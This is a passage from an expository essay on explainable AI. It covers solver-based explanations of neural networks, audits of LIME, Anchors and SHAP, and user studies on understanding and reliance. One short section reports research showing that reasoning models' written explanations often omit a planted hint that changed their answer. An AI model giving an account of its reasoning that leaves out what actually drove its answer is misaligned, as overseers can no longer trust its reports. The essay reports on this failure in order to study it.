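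Rudin argues that when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income and past defaults, a carefully built simple model is often about as accurate as a complex one. In that case the bank loses little accuracy by replacing the network with a readable model, and every explanation can come from the rules that made the decision.

Marques-Silva and Ignatiev (2022), in *Delivering Trustworthy AI through Formal XAI*, reply that readable models can also give poor explanations. They imagine a branch manager whose new interpretable AI gives reasons so long that applicants complain. The problem also occurs in practice. In experiments they cite with state-of-the-art tree-learning programs, often more than 80% of a tree's paths contained tests that the decision did not need. But a program can quickly remove those tests, so they are little reason to use a network instead.

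Another reply is that a lot of data has no meaningful columns. A photograph is a grid of brightness values, and no short rule about individual pixels will recognise a road sign. Erin's bank is somewhere in between. It could have had a clerk or a program record "pays rent" as a column, and then used a readable model. Someone would probably then have noticed that the bank was about to refuse every tenant.

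The strongest reply to Rudin's dilemma, and I think the only direct one, is that an explanation doesn't have to be a second model.

A sufficient reason is a statement about the network itself. It can be far shorter than the network and still hold for every case it covers. The reply helps Erin only if a solver can compute such a reason for a network as large as her bank's.

### Putting a network into logic

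The translation is easiest to follow on a very small network. Kolárik, Fedyukovich and colleagues, in *Formally Explaining Neural Network Classification*, use one with three inputs, here called *a*, *b* and *c*, each between 0 and 4. It has two hidden neurons:

```
h1 = max(0, 2a + c)
h2 = max(0, b - a - c)
class 1 if h1 ≥ 4 × h2, otherwise class 2
```

For the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 3, the neurons output 5 and 0, so the network chooses class 1. To find out why, a program gives the solver the two equations, the permitted ranges, the facts of the case and the statement "the output is class 2". The solver finds that these cannot all be true. The program then drops facts one at a time, as it did for Ben. It can drop *b*, because with a = 1 and c = 3 the second neuron outputs 0 whatever *b* is. It cannot also drop *c*, because a = 1, b = 4, c = 0 gives class 2, and it cannot also drop *a*, because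 a = 0, b = 4, c = 3 also gives class 2. The sufficient reason is that *a* is 1 and *c* is 3.

That reason is true, but it covers few other cases because it requires those exact values. Kolárik and colleagues describe two broader kinds of reason. The first gives ranges, and here the network chooses class 1 whenever *a* is at least 1 and *c* is at least 3. The second can relate features to each other, and here it gives "*a* + *c* is at least 4", which covers all the cases in those ranges and many more. A program can extract this second condition from the solver's proof by Craig interpolation, which finds a condition that follows from the facts of the case and is enough by itself to rule out the other class.

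The broadest condition is also the easiest to read when there are three inputs, but with hundreds it may be a long list of inequalities over weighted sums. Kolárik and colleagues warn that more general explanations are often harder to read. The method in *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) needs one solver query per explanation, while the older program VERIX needs one per feature. But the newer method's running time rises more steeply than VERIX's as the network gets deeper.

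### How large a network a solver can handle

Exact reasons that hold for every possible input are still hard to compute for large networks. In one of its scaling tests, *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* used a network with two hidden layers of 50 neurons. Work on larger networks relies on the weaker guarantee, which covers only inputs close to the one being explained. For an image, this means the network's answer stays the same if certain pixels keep their values and each of the others changes by no more than a set amount.

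*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) saves time by dropping many pixels at once. This is risky because two features can each be unnecessary while at least one of them is needed. For example, the bank would still refuse Ben if only his default or only his income were left open, but with both open he might get the loan. FAME therefore calculates the most that each pixel could push the network towards another answer and adds up these amounts for the batch. If the total can't overturn the network's answer, the program can safely drop the batch. The calculation overestimates by design, so the program may keep unnecessary pixels, which a slower exact solver can then remove.

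The tests used handwritten digits (MNIST) and road signs (GTSRB), with small networks and an ordinary laptop processor. With the exact solver at the end, explanations averaged between 114 and 333 pixels and took between 9 and 138 seconds. For one digit network, the explanations averaged 114 pixels and took 34 seconds, compared with 160 pixels and 57 seconds for the earlier program VERIX+. For one road-sign network, the new method was six times as fast as VERIX+, but its explanations were slightly larger.

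*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) tests larger networks, with up to about 230,000 activations, the points at which the solver may have to consider two cases. When the solver runs out of time on a pixel, the usual method keeps that pixel in the explanation and holds it fixed in later queries. The paper's method instead puts the pixel in a separate group of unknowns and lets it vary in later queries, which makes it easier to find an altered image that changes the network's answer. The result is two groups of pixels, those for which the solver found such an image and those it could not settle. The table gives averages for digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

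| Images and network | Usual method: pixels | Time | New method: pixels | Of these, shown to matter | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 3 layers | 248 | 45 min | 255 | 160 | 10 min |
| Digits, 7 layers | 452 | 4 h | 457 | 207 | 1 h 14 min |
| Photographs, 3 layers | 461 | 2 h 30 min | 462 | 210 | 19 min |
| Photographs, 7 layers | 731 | 7 h 5 min | 733 | 467 | 1 h 49 min |

Under the usual method, the solver did not show that any of the 452 pixels in the second row mattered. They are all in the explanation because it ran out of time. A digit image has 784 pixels, so a reader learns almost nothing from an explanation that lists more than half of them. De Palma and colleagues call such an explanation too coarse to be meaningful. The pixels shown to matter are more useful. In one of the paper's examples, these pixels trace the strokes that would turn the digit into a different one.

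These figures come from very few images, ten for the smaller networks and three for the larger ones. The networks had also been specially trained to resist small changes to the input, and the studies permit different changes. For the digits, De Palma and colleagues let each pixel change by a quarter of its full range and Boumazouza and colleagues by a twentieth, so the running times are not directly comparable.

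Another way to save time is to replace the network with a smaller one. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) uses a simplified network built so that any set of features sufficient there is also sufficient in the original, and it adds detail back when the explanation is too long. A surrogate lacks this property, and Boumazouza and colleagues note that the guarantee on exact reasons computed from a surrogate need not hold for the original model. For example, a solver could correctly prove that being under 30 is sufficient for refusal in Erin's surrogate tree, even though the network grants loans to 25-year-old owners.

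### Checking LIME, Anchors and SHAP against exact reasons

A solver that can handle a model can also test explanations from other methods. LIME and SHAP give a weight to every feature, so a tester first has to decide which features count as the explanation. The Anchors method directly produces a rule, such as "low income and no steady job". The solver then looks for a case that fits the explanation but gets a different decision from the model.

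*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (2019) did this on five datasets for boosted trees, with 50 trees per class. On census data about income, the solver found counterexamples to 61.3% of LIME's explanations. Another 7.9% were sufficient but included unneeded features, and 30.8% were sufficient and minimal. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, only 7.5% were sufficient and minimal. LIME did best on the lending data, where 75.6% were. Anchors did no better overall, and on two datasets the solver refuted more than 99% of its explanations.

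A refuted explanation may fit people who got opposite decisions. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev illustrate this with two friends, Clive and Bessie. A bank refuses Clive a loan because he is between 30 and 45 and earns between 50,000 and 70,000, but the same bank approved Bessie's loan for exactly the same reasons. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev report that earlier studies found similar situations with a frequency of up to 99.7% for some datasets and models.

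These failure rates depend on a strict standard, under which a single counterexample among the possible inputs refutes an explanation, even if no such person exists. Anchors were not designed to meet this standard. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) introduced an early version that aimed for rules that hold in about 95% of matching cases, so a rule can meet its target and still fail the solver's test. The right standard depends on the use. A 95% rule may be good enough for a developer who wants a rough idea of what a model does, but it gives an applicant in the other 5% a false statement about her own chances.

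The older methods score better when impossible cases are excluded, but still not well. *Eliminating The Impossible, Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2022) gave the solver background knowledge about which combinations of values can occur. In one of its comparisons, the typical share of correct explanations was then more than 80% for SHAP, 60% for Anchors and 40% for LIME. The vast majority of the correct explanations still contained unnecessary features.

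*Extending XReason* (2025) also found little agreement with exact results when it compared rankings of features for a model that detects attacks on computer networks. The average correlation with the exact method's ranking was 0.14 for SHAP and 0.18 for LIME, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. SHAP gave the same ranking every time the researchers ran it twice on the same case, so a method can be consistent and still disagree with the exact result. The low correlations are weaker evidence than a counterexample because a SHAP score measures a feature's average influence and was not meant to measure sufficiency.

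The older methods can still be useful inside an exact one. Kolárik and colleagues describe programs that use LIME or SHAP scores to choose the order in which to try dropping features. Poor scores may make the explanation longer than necessary, but they will not make it false, because the solver still checks every step.

### The same decision with much less confidence

Exact reasons have a weakness of their own, which Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026), in *Beyond Explaining Predictions*, measured in boosted trees. Such a model adds up the outputs of its trees to get a score *S*. It chooses one class if the score is at least zero and the other if it is below zero, and it converts the score into a confidence between 0 and 1:

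```
confidence in the positive class = 1 / (1 + e^(-S))
```

A sufficient reason guarantees only that the score stays on the same side of zero. Suppose a model grants a loan with a score of 4, which is a confidence of 98%. The sufficient reason for that decision may also cover an applicant with a score of 0.1, which is a confidence of 52%. Both applicants get the loan, but someone who reads the reason next to "98%" will probably think that the facts in it are enough to produce a confidence that high.

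Chagas and colleagues replaced the solver's yes-or-no question with a search for the lowest confidence among all the cases that fit a reason. They used four public datasets and explained 100 cases from each class. The results for the positive class were:

| Dataset (features) | Confidence on the case | Guaranteed by the reason | Features in the reason | Guaranteed by the longer reason | Features in the longer reason |
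|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC (10) | 0.84 | 0.59 | 3.5 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| Adult (14) | 0.87 | 0.58 | 4.9 | 0.84 | 6.7 |
| Mushroom (22) | 0.99 | 0.62 | 3.3 | 0.99 | 8.0 |
| Spambase (57) | 0.92 | 0.52 | 13.3 | 0.89 | 19.1 |

In Spambase, a junk email dataset, an average confidence of 0.92 falls to a guarantee of 0.52, barely better than a coin toss. The last two columns show a remedy, in which the program drops a feature only if the score of every matching case stays above a chosen threshold, here 75% of the original score. Explanations then need about six more features in Spambase and about two more in Adult. The simple procedure of testing features one at a time still works because fixing more features can never lower the guarantee.

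In between 1% and 34% of cases, depending on the dataset and class, the program found another reason of the same length that guaranteed more confidence. A reason that guarantees more confidence need not contain all the features of the original. For one person in the Adult data, the original five features guaranteed a confidence of 0.51. A set of six guaranteed 0.89 but left out the person's age and occupation, which were both among the original five.

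The guaranteed figure is a worst case over all possible inputs, so it may come from a combination of values that no real email or applicant has. The confidence is also only the model's own score. A model can be 98% confident and wrong, and a reason that preserves its confidence then also preserves the error.

### Turning logic into prose, and questions into logic

Before Ana can use a set such as {income, job}, it has to be turned into a sentence, a step called verbalisation. MYCIN used fixed templates for this. A language model writes more naturally and can adapt to the reader, but the solver's proof covers only the set of features, not the sentence. Suppose the language model writes, "To get a loan, you need a high income and a steady job." This sentence mentions both features and nothing else, but it is false, because the bank lends to anyone with a high income and no past default. The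 language model has turned a proof of what was enough for a refusal into a claim about what is necessary for a loan.

It is also easy to misstate what an explanation guarantees. "These pixels determined the answer" omits the condition that the other pixels change only slightly. "These facts made the model certain" is a claim about confidence, which an ordinary sufficient reason does not support.

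A program can catch some of these errors by extracting the features mentioned in the sentence and comparing them with the solver's set. This would expose an invented or missing feature but would miss the false sentence about income and a job. A stronger check translates the sentence back into logic and uses the solver to test whether it is true of the model. This catches the reversed condition if the second translation is right, but a language model could make the same mistake in both translations. For a model as small as the four loan rules, a developer can avoid the problem by generating the letters for all sixteen kinds of applicant in advance and having a person check them.

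Errors can also arise when the language model translates a user's question for the solver. Ana asks, "Can I get a loan without a steady job?" If the language model keeps her income fixed at its present level, the solver proves that she can't. If it lets her income vary, the solver finds that she can, by earning more. Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions, and Ana sees only one of them. Printing the interpreted question above the answer, as MYCIN did when a doctor typed WHY, would let her notice if it wasn't the question she meant.

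While Dovier and colleagues were writing their model, ChatGPT made an error of this kind by giving them a rule about the wrong matter. They caught it by comparing the rule with the law. One example can't establish an error rate, and a rate measured in one subject would not transfer easily to another, since legal terms are far easier to misread than four yes-or-no facts about a loan.

### When a language model explains itself

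A language model can also answer the question itself, without the solver, and write out its reasoning. This text may not describe what produced the answer, and there is no formal proof to compare it with, even though it may look just like a verbalised proof, with numbered steps and a conclusion.

Researchers test whether an explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a note that an expert favours a certain option, and selecting the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer. The hint evidently affected those answers, so a faithful explanation should mention it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) reports such tests on models that write out their reasoning before answering. The written reasoning usually left out the hint. The models date from early 2025, so the exact rates may differ for newer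 ones.

The test detects one kind of unfaithfulness, the omission of a cause that the researchers planted. A model that mentions the hint may still leave out other influences. When the bank's four rules produce a decision, an auditor can check every sentence of the explanation against them. To check a language model's own account of its answer, the auditor can only change the input, see whether the answer changes, and compare the result with what the model wrote.

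## Controlled experiments on understanding

A program can prove that an explanation is true and shorten it to fit the question, but a reader may still get the next case wrong. Experiments on understanding therefore often end by testing participants on new cases.

### Flowers, mushrooms and cacti

Saribatur and colleagues tested whether people learn more from an explanation once a program has removed or clustered the details that make no difference. They invented one rule each for flowers, mushrooms and cacti, and chose neutral outcomes, such as whether a mushroom is "tolerant".

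Participants first saw two specimens of the same kind, both of which met the rule, and read an explanation for each. The full explanation for one cactus gave five reasons why it grew slowly: it was "adaptive" (it had many arms and was short), its shape was not leaf-like, it had few spines, it had flowers and its stem was thick. Participants then classified six new cacti, three of which met the rule, with no explanation shown.

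The survey software randomly assigned people to four versions of the explanation. Nineteen people read the full version, 19 read a clustered version, 15 read a version with details removed, and 44 read a version with both simplifications. Saribatur and colleagues give the sample as 99, but these groups add up to 97, as do the numbers of women, men and others. This discrepancy is minor, but the uneven group sizes matter more because a group of 15 gives a much less precise average than a group of 44.

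Participants who read clustered explanations classified more specimens correctly than those who read the full ones, whether or not the program had also removed details. Chance alone would produce differences this large 0.9% and 1.6% of the time in the two comparisons, below the usual 5% threshold for significance. But four groups make six pairs, and a strict correction for testing all six would lower the threshold to about 0.8%, which neither comparison meets, so the gain in accuracy needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

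Clustering may have helped by including more of the rule in each explanation, as well as by making explanations simpler. Someone who reads that a flower has a scent partly because it lives in "water or mud" learns that either habitat would do, which they would not learn if the explanation mentioned only water. They can then use this when the test includes a flower from a muddy habitat.

Saribatur and colleagues say that removing details reduces effort, which they measured by answer time. Their evidence comes from the group that got both clustering and removal, which answered faster than the group with full explanations and the group with clustering only. The clustering-only comparison isolates the effect of removal, so it supports the claim that removing details speeds people up once a program has clustered the rest. The 15 participants who got removal alone were neither significantly faster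 nor significantly more accurate than those who read the full explanations.

The groups did not differ significantly in their confidence or in how useful they rated the explanations. A researcher who had asked only for opinions would have concluded that the four versions were equally good. Participants had some sense of when they were right, as their confidence averaged 80 out of 100 for correct answers and 69 for wrong ones.

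All four groups had explanations, so the experiment cannot show how much anyone learned from them. Participants also saw a table of each specimen's attributes and could have guessed part of the rule by comparing the two examples.

### The vegetarian pizza

An experiment in Dresden on description logics included a group that received no explanations. Description logics are formal languages for defining concepts and the relations between them. Developers use them to write ontologies such as the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, and a program called a reasoner works out what follows from the definitions.

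Users are often puzzled when a conclusion they expect does not follow. Suppose an ontology lists the ingredients of a pizza Margherita, all of them vegetarian, and defines a vegetarian product as one with only vegetarian ingredients. The reasoner will not conclude that the Margherita is vegetarian, because the ontology does not rule out other ingredients. A program can explain this with a counterexample, such as a Margherita with ham. Or it can use abduction, which means finding statements that would make the conclusion follow if added, in this case that a Margherita has no other ingredients.

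*In the Heart of the Beholder*, by Borgwardt, Hirsch and colleagues, compares the two methods in the fifth of eight studies on explanations for description logics. In the first four, participants preferred shorter proofs to longer ones and trees to running text, but the researchers found it difficult to draw conclusions from the numbers.

This time they recruited computer science students from a course on formal systems. Each student saw three examples of a conclusion that does not follow, with a counterexample, the result of abduction or no explanation. After each example, the student decided which of several similar statements followed from the ontology. One example dealt with a common mistake about combining properties, which is to assume that a pizza with a spicy topping and a vegetable topping must have a spicy vegetable on it.

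| Explanation | Students | Average score out of 24 | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 21.2 | 15 |
| Counterexample | 24 | 21.5 | 16 |
| Abduction | 21 | 20.8 | 6 |

The differences between the groups are far from significant, and without the one student who scored 6, the abduction group would have averaged about 21.6 and come first.

Borgwardt and colleagues had calculated that they needed 158 students for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference, but they got 63. The test was also too easy. Students with no explanation scored 88%, which left the other two groups little room to do better (a ceiling effect). The result is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are useless, and no evidence about people who would have found the questions hard.

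For the sixth study, the researchers interviewed 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, while they worked. The users had to repair an ontology so that a missing conclusion would follow, for example that a pizza called American Hot is spicy. They did this without an explanation, then with each of the two methods, abduction and counterexamples. Sixteen preferred abduction to no explanation, and 15 preferred counterexamples to no explanation. When they compared the two methods, ten chose abduction and six chose counterexamples.

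These users may well have been right that the explanations helped them, because they had to find a statement to add, which is what abduction produces, whereas the students had to recognise what follows. But a statement can make the conclusion follow and still be false, as "Every pizza is spicy" would for the American Hot. The interviews recorded what people found useful, and a user who accepted a bad repair might have been as satisfied as one who accepted a good one.

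### Already knowing half of the proof

Alrabbaa and colleagues' tool Evonne hides familiar parts of a proof, but they had not yet tested whether people with background knowledge need less explanation.

Borgwardt and colleagues took up that question in their seventh study, with 95 participants from an online platform. Each participant read two proofs in Evonne, one about magical artefacts and one about science fiction. The researchers invented these subjects so that nobody would already know them. Before one of the proofs, the participant watched a video that explained the background to about half of that proof's steps. The proof then appeared with its steps collapsed, and the participant clicked to open them and filled in five blanks in a text about the proof.

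The researchers expected people who had watched the video to click less, finish sooner and find the task easier. They found no significant difference in any of these or in the answers.

The order of the tasks had a much clearer effect than the video. Including the seven people from a follow-up study, 56 of 102 participants took longer on the proof with the video and 46 on the proof without it. But 77 took longer on whichever proof came first, evidently because most participants were still learning what the task was.

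The eighth study, a follow-up, repeated the procedure with seven people who knew some logic and asked them afterwards what they had done. Their answers revealed several faults in the design. Participants could pass the test by following the wording of the text, without opening the proof. Others opened every step because they did not trust the video. The instructions also conflicted, since participants had to answer questions about the proof but were supposed to click only when necessary. The amount of clicking therefore varied widely, for reasons unrelated to what participants knew.

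The logicians did tend to rate the proof with the video as slightly easy and the other as slightly difficult, but with seven people this is only weak evidence. Hiding familiar steps, as Evonne does, could still be a good idea, but these two studies don't show whether it is.

### Rules that helped players and rules that hurt them

Effects are clearer in research on inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces logical rules from examples. Researchers can give people the rules and measure whether those people get better at the task. The AI researcher Donald Michie proposed such improvement as a criterion for what he called ultra-strong machine learning.

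*Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) tested whether a learning program called Metagol met the criterion. Participants tried to learn a relational concept from examples. Such a concept depends on how several things are connected, as "grandparent" does. They could not learn it this way, but they could apply the definition the program had learned. These people had a lot to gain from an explanation, unlike the students in Dresden, who mostly knew the answers without one.

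Another of their experiments concerned intermediate concepts that a learning program invents while it builds its rules. For example, a concept meaning "has a steady job and low debt" could shorten the bank's rules. A person would call it something like "financially stable", but a program may call it "p1". Muggleton and colleagues found that people's understanding of the rules depended on how complex the rules were and whether they contained anonymous names like "p1".

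Rules can also make people worse at a task. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a board game with the same structure as noughts and crosses but a different layout. Players take turns occupying cells on islands, and win by holding three cells on one island or three with the same resource. Participants chose between two moves. Some also got explanations in words and pictures, which the researchers generated from rules a program had learned.

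The rules are easier to follow for noughts and crosses itself. They use the idea of a pair, which is two of a player's marks in a line whose third square is empty.

1. To win at once, complete a line.
2. To win with your next move, make a move that leaves you with two pairs and your opponent with none. The opponent can block only one of them.
3. To win one move later than that, make a move that leaves you with exactly one pair, such that after your opponent blocks it you can apply rule 2.

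To apply Rule 2, a player only has to look at the board after the move. An earlier program by some of the same researchers had no concept of a pair, and its version of the rule amounted to "make a move after which your opponent has no reply that stops you from winning". That version is also correct, but the player has to imagine every reply. Rule 3 requires some of this looking ahead even with pairs.

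Ai and colleagues proposed that a rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window", which limits both the length of the rule and how much a person has to keep in mind while carrying it out. They found that people who got explanations within the window did significantly better than people who learned the game by themselves, and people who got explanations outside it did significantly worse. The worse results may be because a player who loses track of a long rule has neither the rule nor the rough strategy they would have developed alone.

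The window explains why a faithful explanation can do harm, but the evidence comes from simple games, where every position has a best move and players act on the rule themselves. Ana, by contrast, only has to understand what the bank did. If she stops reading a long explanation, she misses the explanation but is otherwise no worse off.

The order in which people learn tasks can also affect how much they understand. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Muggleton and Schmid (2022) found a pair of tasks that people understood better when they learned them in one order than in the other. They also found a pair for which explanations of the first task improved people's understanding of the second. A test given straight after the first task would have missed that benefit. These findings show that such tasks exist, but they don't establish a general rule about what to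 teach first.

### The same rules as a list or a table

Changing the format of a model can affect how well people understand it even if the model's decisions stay the same. The bank's four rules, for instance, fit into a decision table:

| Past default | High income | Steady job | Low debt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Any | Any | Any | Refuse |
| No | Yes | Any | Any | Grant |
| No | No | Yes | Yes | Grant |
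| No | No | Yes | No | Refuse |
| No | No | No | Any | Refuse |

Ana can find her case in the last row of the table without keeping track of which earlier rules failed, which she has to do with the list. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, by Xuan, Small and colleagues, describes in its review of earlier work an experiment in which Huysmans and colleagues compared decision tables, trees and rules. Participants had to derive the model's output and identify the influence of its features, and tables had a significant advantage.

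A format that suits one task may not suit another. Lage and colleagues, whose work the same review covers, had people do three tasks with readable models. In the bank example, these would be working out the decision for a new applicant, checking a decision somebody else had worked out, and predicting whether the decision would change if the applicant found a job. The table makes the first two easy, but for the third the reader has to find a second row and compare it with the first.

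How well people understand a model also depends on which question an explanation answers. In an experiment by Lim and colleagues, people learned about a decision tree from answers to "Why?", "Why not?", "How to?" or "What if?", and those who got answers to "Why?" understood it best. "Why not?" may be the best question about one surprising decision but a poor way to learn how the whole tree works, which would explain the apparent conflict with the finding that people mostly ask contrastive questions.

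Bell and colleagues compared two readable models, a linear regression and a decision tree, with a black-box model on questions of public policy, and concluded that the black box could be just as explainable. One possible reason is that the readable models gave people more information than they could handle.

### Reading more into an explanation than it contains

In their own experiment, Xuan and colleagues tested whether people notice what an explanation leaves out. They used two readable models, a decision tree and a logistic regression (a weighted sum of features converted into a probability), so that every explanation would be true of the model. Each of the 200 participants saw explanations of one model, presented as a tool that predicts the risk of a disease.

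The explanations came in four forms. The first was the whole model, drawn as a tree or written as an equation with its weights. The second was a counterfactual, which gave a minimal change and the new values, such as "Had your glucose been 150 and your BMI 30, the prediction would have been low risk." The third was a bar chart of each feature's overall importance to the model. The fourth was a decision surface, which charted how one person's result would change with two of the features.

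For each explanation, participants judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation settled only one of the two. The table gives the share of correct answers for the statements that the explanations settled.

| Explanation | Correct when the explanation settled the matter |
|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% |
| Bar chart of importance | 68% |
| Counterfactual | 53% |
| Whole model | 50% |

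Guessing would get about a third of these right. People who could see the entire model, which gave them everything they needed to work out the answer, were right only half the time. Most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, so a loan applicant might do about as well and an auditor considerably better.

Participants did worse when the explanation did not give them enough information to judge a statement. Even with the counterfactual explanation, which had the best result, only 39% recognised that they could not tell. "Impossible to infer" was the right answer to four of the eight statements, but participants chose it fewer than twice on average.

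Their mistakes were natural. People who saw how two features affected one person's result concluded that those two features were the most important. People who saw a decision tree tended to assume that the feature at the top mattered most. In the tree for the bank's rules, that feature is a past default, which was irrelevant to Ana's refusal. A reader who followed every branch correctly could still wrongly believe that it mattered most in her case.

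People who read too much into the explanation were no less confident than those who noticed that information was missing, and for the bar chart and the whole model they were significantly more confident. Because they did not notice the gap, they had no reason to feel unsure. In the experiment with flowers and cacti, people had been more confident when they were right, but the rule there always determined an answer.

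Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are also easy to misread. In support of this, people understood the two charts best but were worse at seeing their limits than those of the counterfactual. But the pattern comes from only four kinds of explanation, each tested with different statements, and some statements may have been more tempting than others. The pattern also did not appear across individuals, as participants who scored high on what the explanations contained were no worse than others at noticing what was missing.

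### Explanations from delivery drones

Ratings of understanding may reflect how informed people feel more than what they could do with the information. Mualla, Tchappi and colleagues (2021), in *The Quest of Parsimonious XAI*, collected ratings and asked factual questions. Their 90 participants watched a simulation in which drones, programmed as BDI agents, delivered packages in a city and explained what they were doing. The simulation included problems, such as a damaged package or a drone that had to ignore a nearby package because its battery was low.

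The experiment had three groups of 30 participants. The first group saw explanations through a fixed filter, which let through only those above a set priority. The second group had a filter that adapted to how complicated the situation was. The third group had the adaptive filter and also got contrastive explanations when something unexpected happened.

| | Fixed filter | Adaptive filter | Adaptive filter and contrastive explanations |
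|---|---|---|---|
| Own rating of understanding, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| Average error in the number of packages delivered (30) | 15.0 | 10.7 | 7.8 |
| Average error in the number of problems (12) | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.3 |

The third group did significantly better on the ratings than the first group, but not significantly better than the second, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that contrast helps beyond what the filter already does. Contrastive explanations were shorter than full ones in Winikoff's simulations, but they were not clearly easier to understand in this experiment.

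The answers to the factual questions differed in the same direction as the ratings, but Mualla and colleagues did not test whether those differences were significant. The questions also measured how well people had followed events. A participant's count of the 12 problems could be right or wrong whether or not they understood why the drones had changed their plans.

### When people reason differently from the program

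The experiments above treated the model's output as the right answer. In *Formal Arguments, Preferences, and Natural Language Interfaces to Humans*, Cerutti, Tintarev and Oren instead tested whether the conclusions people draw from a set of arguments match those of a formal theory. This matters for argument-based justifications because a lawyer who reads the argument for snatch theft, the objection and the reply will judge for herself whether the reply succeeds.

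Each participant read one short text in ordinary English. In the basic version, two people disagree and the text gives a reason to prefer the second person's view. For example, a politician claims that a region would be poorer if it became independent, and a financial expert presents a document indicating that it would not. The theory supports the expert's conclusion. The extended version adds information that weakens the expert's case, in this example more recent research that conflicts with the document. The theory then supports neither side.

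Cerutti and colleagues wrote such texts on four topics and asked participants whether the first person was right, the second person was right, or they could not tell. The table shows the share of participants who agreed with the theory.

| Topic | Basic version | Extended version |
|---|---|---|
| Weather forecast | 50% | 63% |
| Politics | 63% | 68% |
| Buying a used car | 68% | 52% |
| Romantic relationship | 69% | 16% |

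In most cases, the theory's conclusion was the most popular one. The exceptions arose when people drew on knowledge that was not in the text. The basic versions about the weather and the car had the same logical form, but 45% of those who read about the weather said they could not tell, compared with 32% for the car. Many of them gave reasons related to the subject, and one wrote that all weather forecasts are notoriously inaccurate.

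In the extended version about a relationship, nearly half sided with the first person and only 4 of 25 said they could not tell. People may be less willing to suspend judgement about love than about regional finances. But the added argument also attacked the other side differently from those in the other texts, so the topic may not be the cause.

Agreement with the theory was highest in the basic version about a relationship, but participants there mostly rejected the theory's premise that the second person was more trustworthy. Their median agreement with that premise was 2 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 6.5 for the car. They reached the program's conclusion in some other way. Researchers who tested only whether people could predict the program's decisions would conclude that these participants understood it.

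The groups were small, with 16 to 25 people for each text, and more than half of those who began the study failed an English test and could not continue. The researchers wrote the texts by hand to make them fluent. An automatic translation of the formal arguments would probably have been harder to follow.

### Why the results disagree

The difficulty of the task plausibly accounts for much of the disagreement. An explanation can raise a score only if people would fail without it and can use it. The Dresden students hardly ever failed. Muggleton and colleagues' participants could not learn the concept from examples but could apply the definition, so they improved. Some of the game players got rules that were too hard to carry out, and did worse than they would have without them. However, the experiments also differ in their participants, subject matter and tests.

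The length of an explanation matters less than one might expect. Removing details from the explanations about plants did not make people significantly more accurate, whereas replacing "water" with "water or mud" did, although it makes the sentence longer. The cognitive window limits both length and how much the reader has to work out and remember, and the second limit seems at least as important. For example, the rule "Make a move after which your opponent has no reply that stops you from winning" is short, but to follow it the reader has to work out the opponent's possible replies.

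Practice can easily hide an effect. Most of these experiments lasted well under an hour, and the study with the folded proofs shows that people may spend much of that time working out what to do. After months of working with the same rules, a loan officer might start using an explanation that confused her on the first day, or she might stop reading it, and a single session would not show either change.

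The largest source of disagreement may be how researchers measure understanding. The Protégé users liked their explanations, but nobody reported whether the explanations helped them make better repairs. The people who classified plants did better with clustering but didn't rate the explanations more highly. If these experiments had swapped measures, they might have seemed to support opposite conclusions.

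Borgwardt and colleagues recommend testing a study on a few people first, mixing easy and hard questions, and checking that participants learned what they were supposed to. They also prefer to have a researcher present, who can see at once when somebody has misunderstood the instructions. Their advice on subject matter is less definite because every choice has a drawback. People bring their own beliefs to topics such as pizzas and films, and they find invented words such as "woal" hard to remember.

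The loan rules could be used in a test that follows most of this advice and also catches over-interpretation. Participants would read that the bank refused Ana because she has a low income and no steady job, and that these two facts were enough. They would then judge other applicants, with "cannot tell" as a possible answer. An applicant with a low income, no job and a past default is easy to judge, since the same two facts apply. An applicant with a low income and a steady job is harder, and anyone who answers "grant" has treated a reason that was enough for refusal as the only possible reason. A second group would see only Ana's details and the decision, to show whether the explanation had caused or prevented the mistake.

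## Controlled experiments on trust and reliance, and the reviews that pool them

Suppose a bank tests a loan officer on 100 old loans. The bank knows which borrowers repaid, and she has to say whether each one did. A program advises her, and its advice is right in 80 cases. In a second test, with 100 similar loans and equally accurate advice, the program also explains its advice on each loan.

| | Advice only | Advice with explanations |
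|---|---|---|
| Right advice she accepts | 70 of 80 (87.5%) | 76 of 80 (95%) |
| Wrong advice she accepts | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 17.5 points | 5 points |
| Correct decisions | 76 | 78 |

Because there are only two possible answers, she is correct whenever she rejects wrong advice. Without explanations, she accepts 70 right answers and rejects 6 wrong ones, which makes 76 correct decisions. With explanations, she makes 78. She may well also report more trust in the program, so a researcher who measured trust and accuracy would record two improvements. But she now accepts nearly all of the program's advice and is worse at telling good advice from bad.

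We can also calculate her score from the program's 80, which she would have matched by accepting all its advice unread. Subtracting the right advice she rejected and adding the wrong advice she rejected gives 80 − 10 + 6 = 76 in the first test and 80 − 4 + 2 = 78 in the second. She can beat the program only if she rejects more wrong answers than right ones, which she doesn't do in either test.

Her small gain also depends on the program's accuracy. If her acceptance rates stay the same, explanations raise her score only when the advice is right more than about 73% of the time. If the advice were right in only 50 cases out of 100, explanations would reduce her correct decisions from about 59 to about 53. An experiment with an accurate program can therefore make explanations look useful when they only made people more likely to follow its advice.

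### Trust in a pancake robot and a rescue drone

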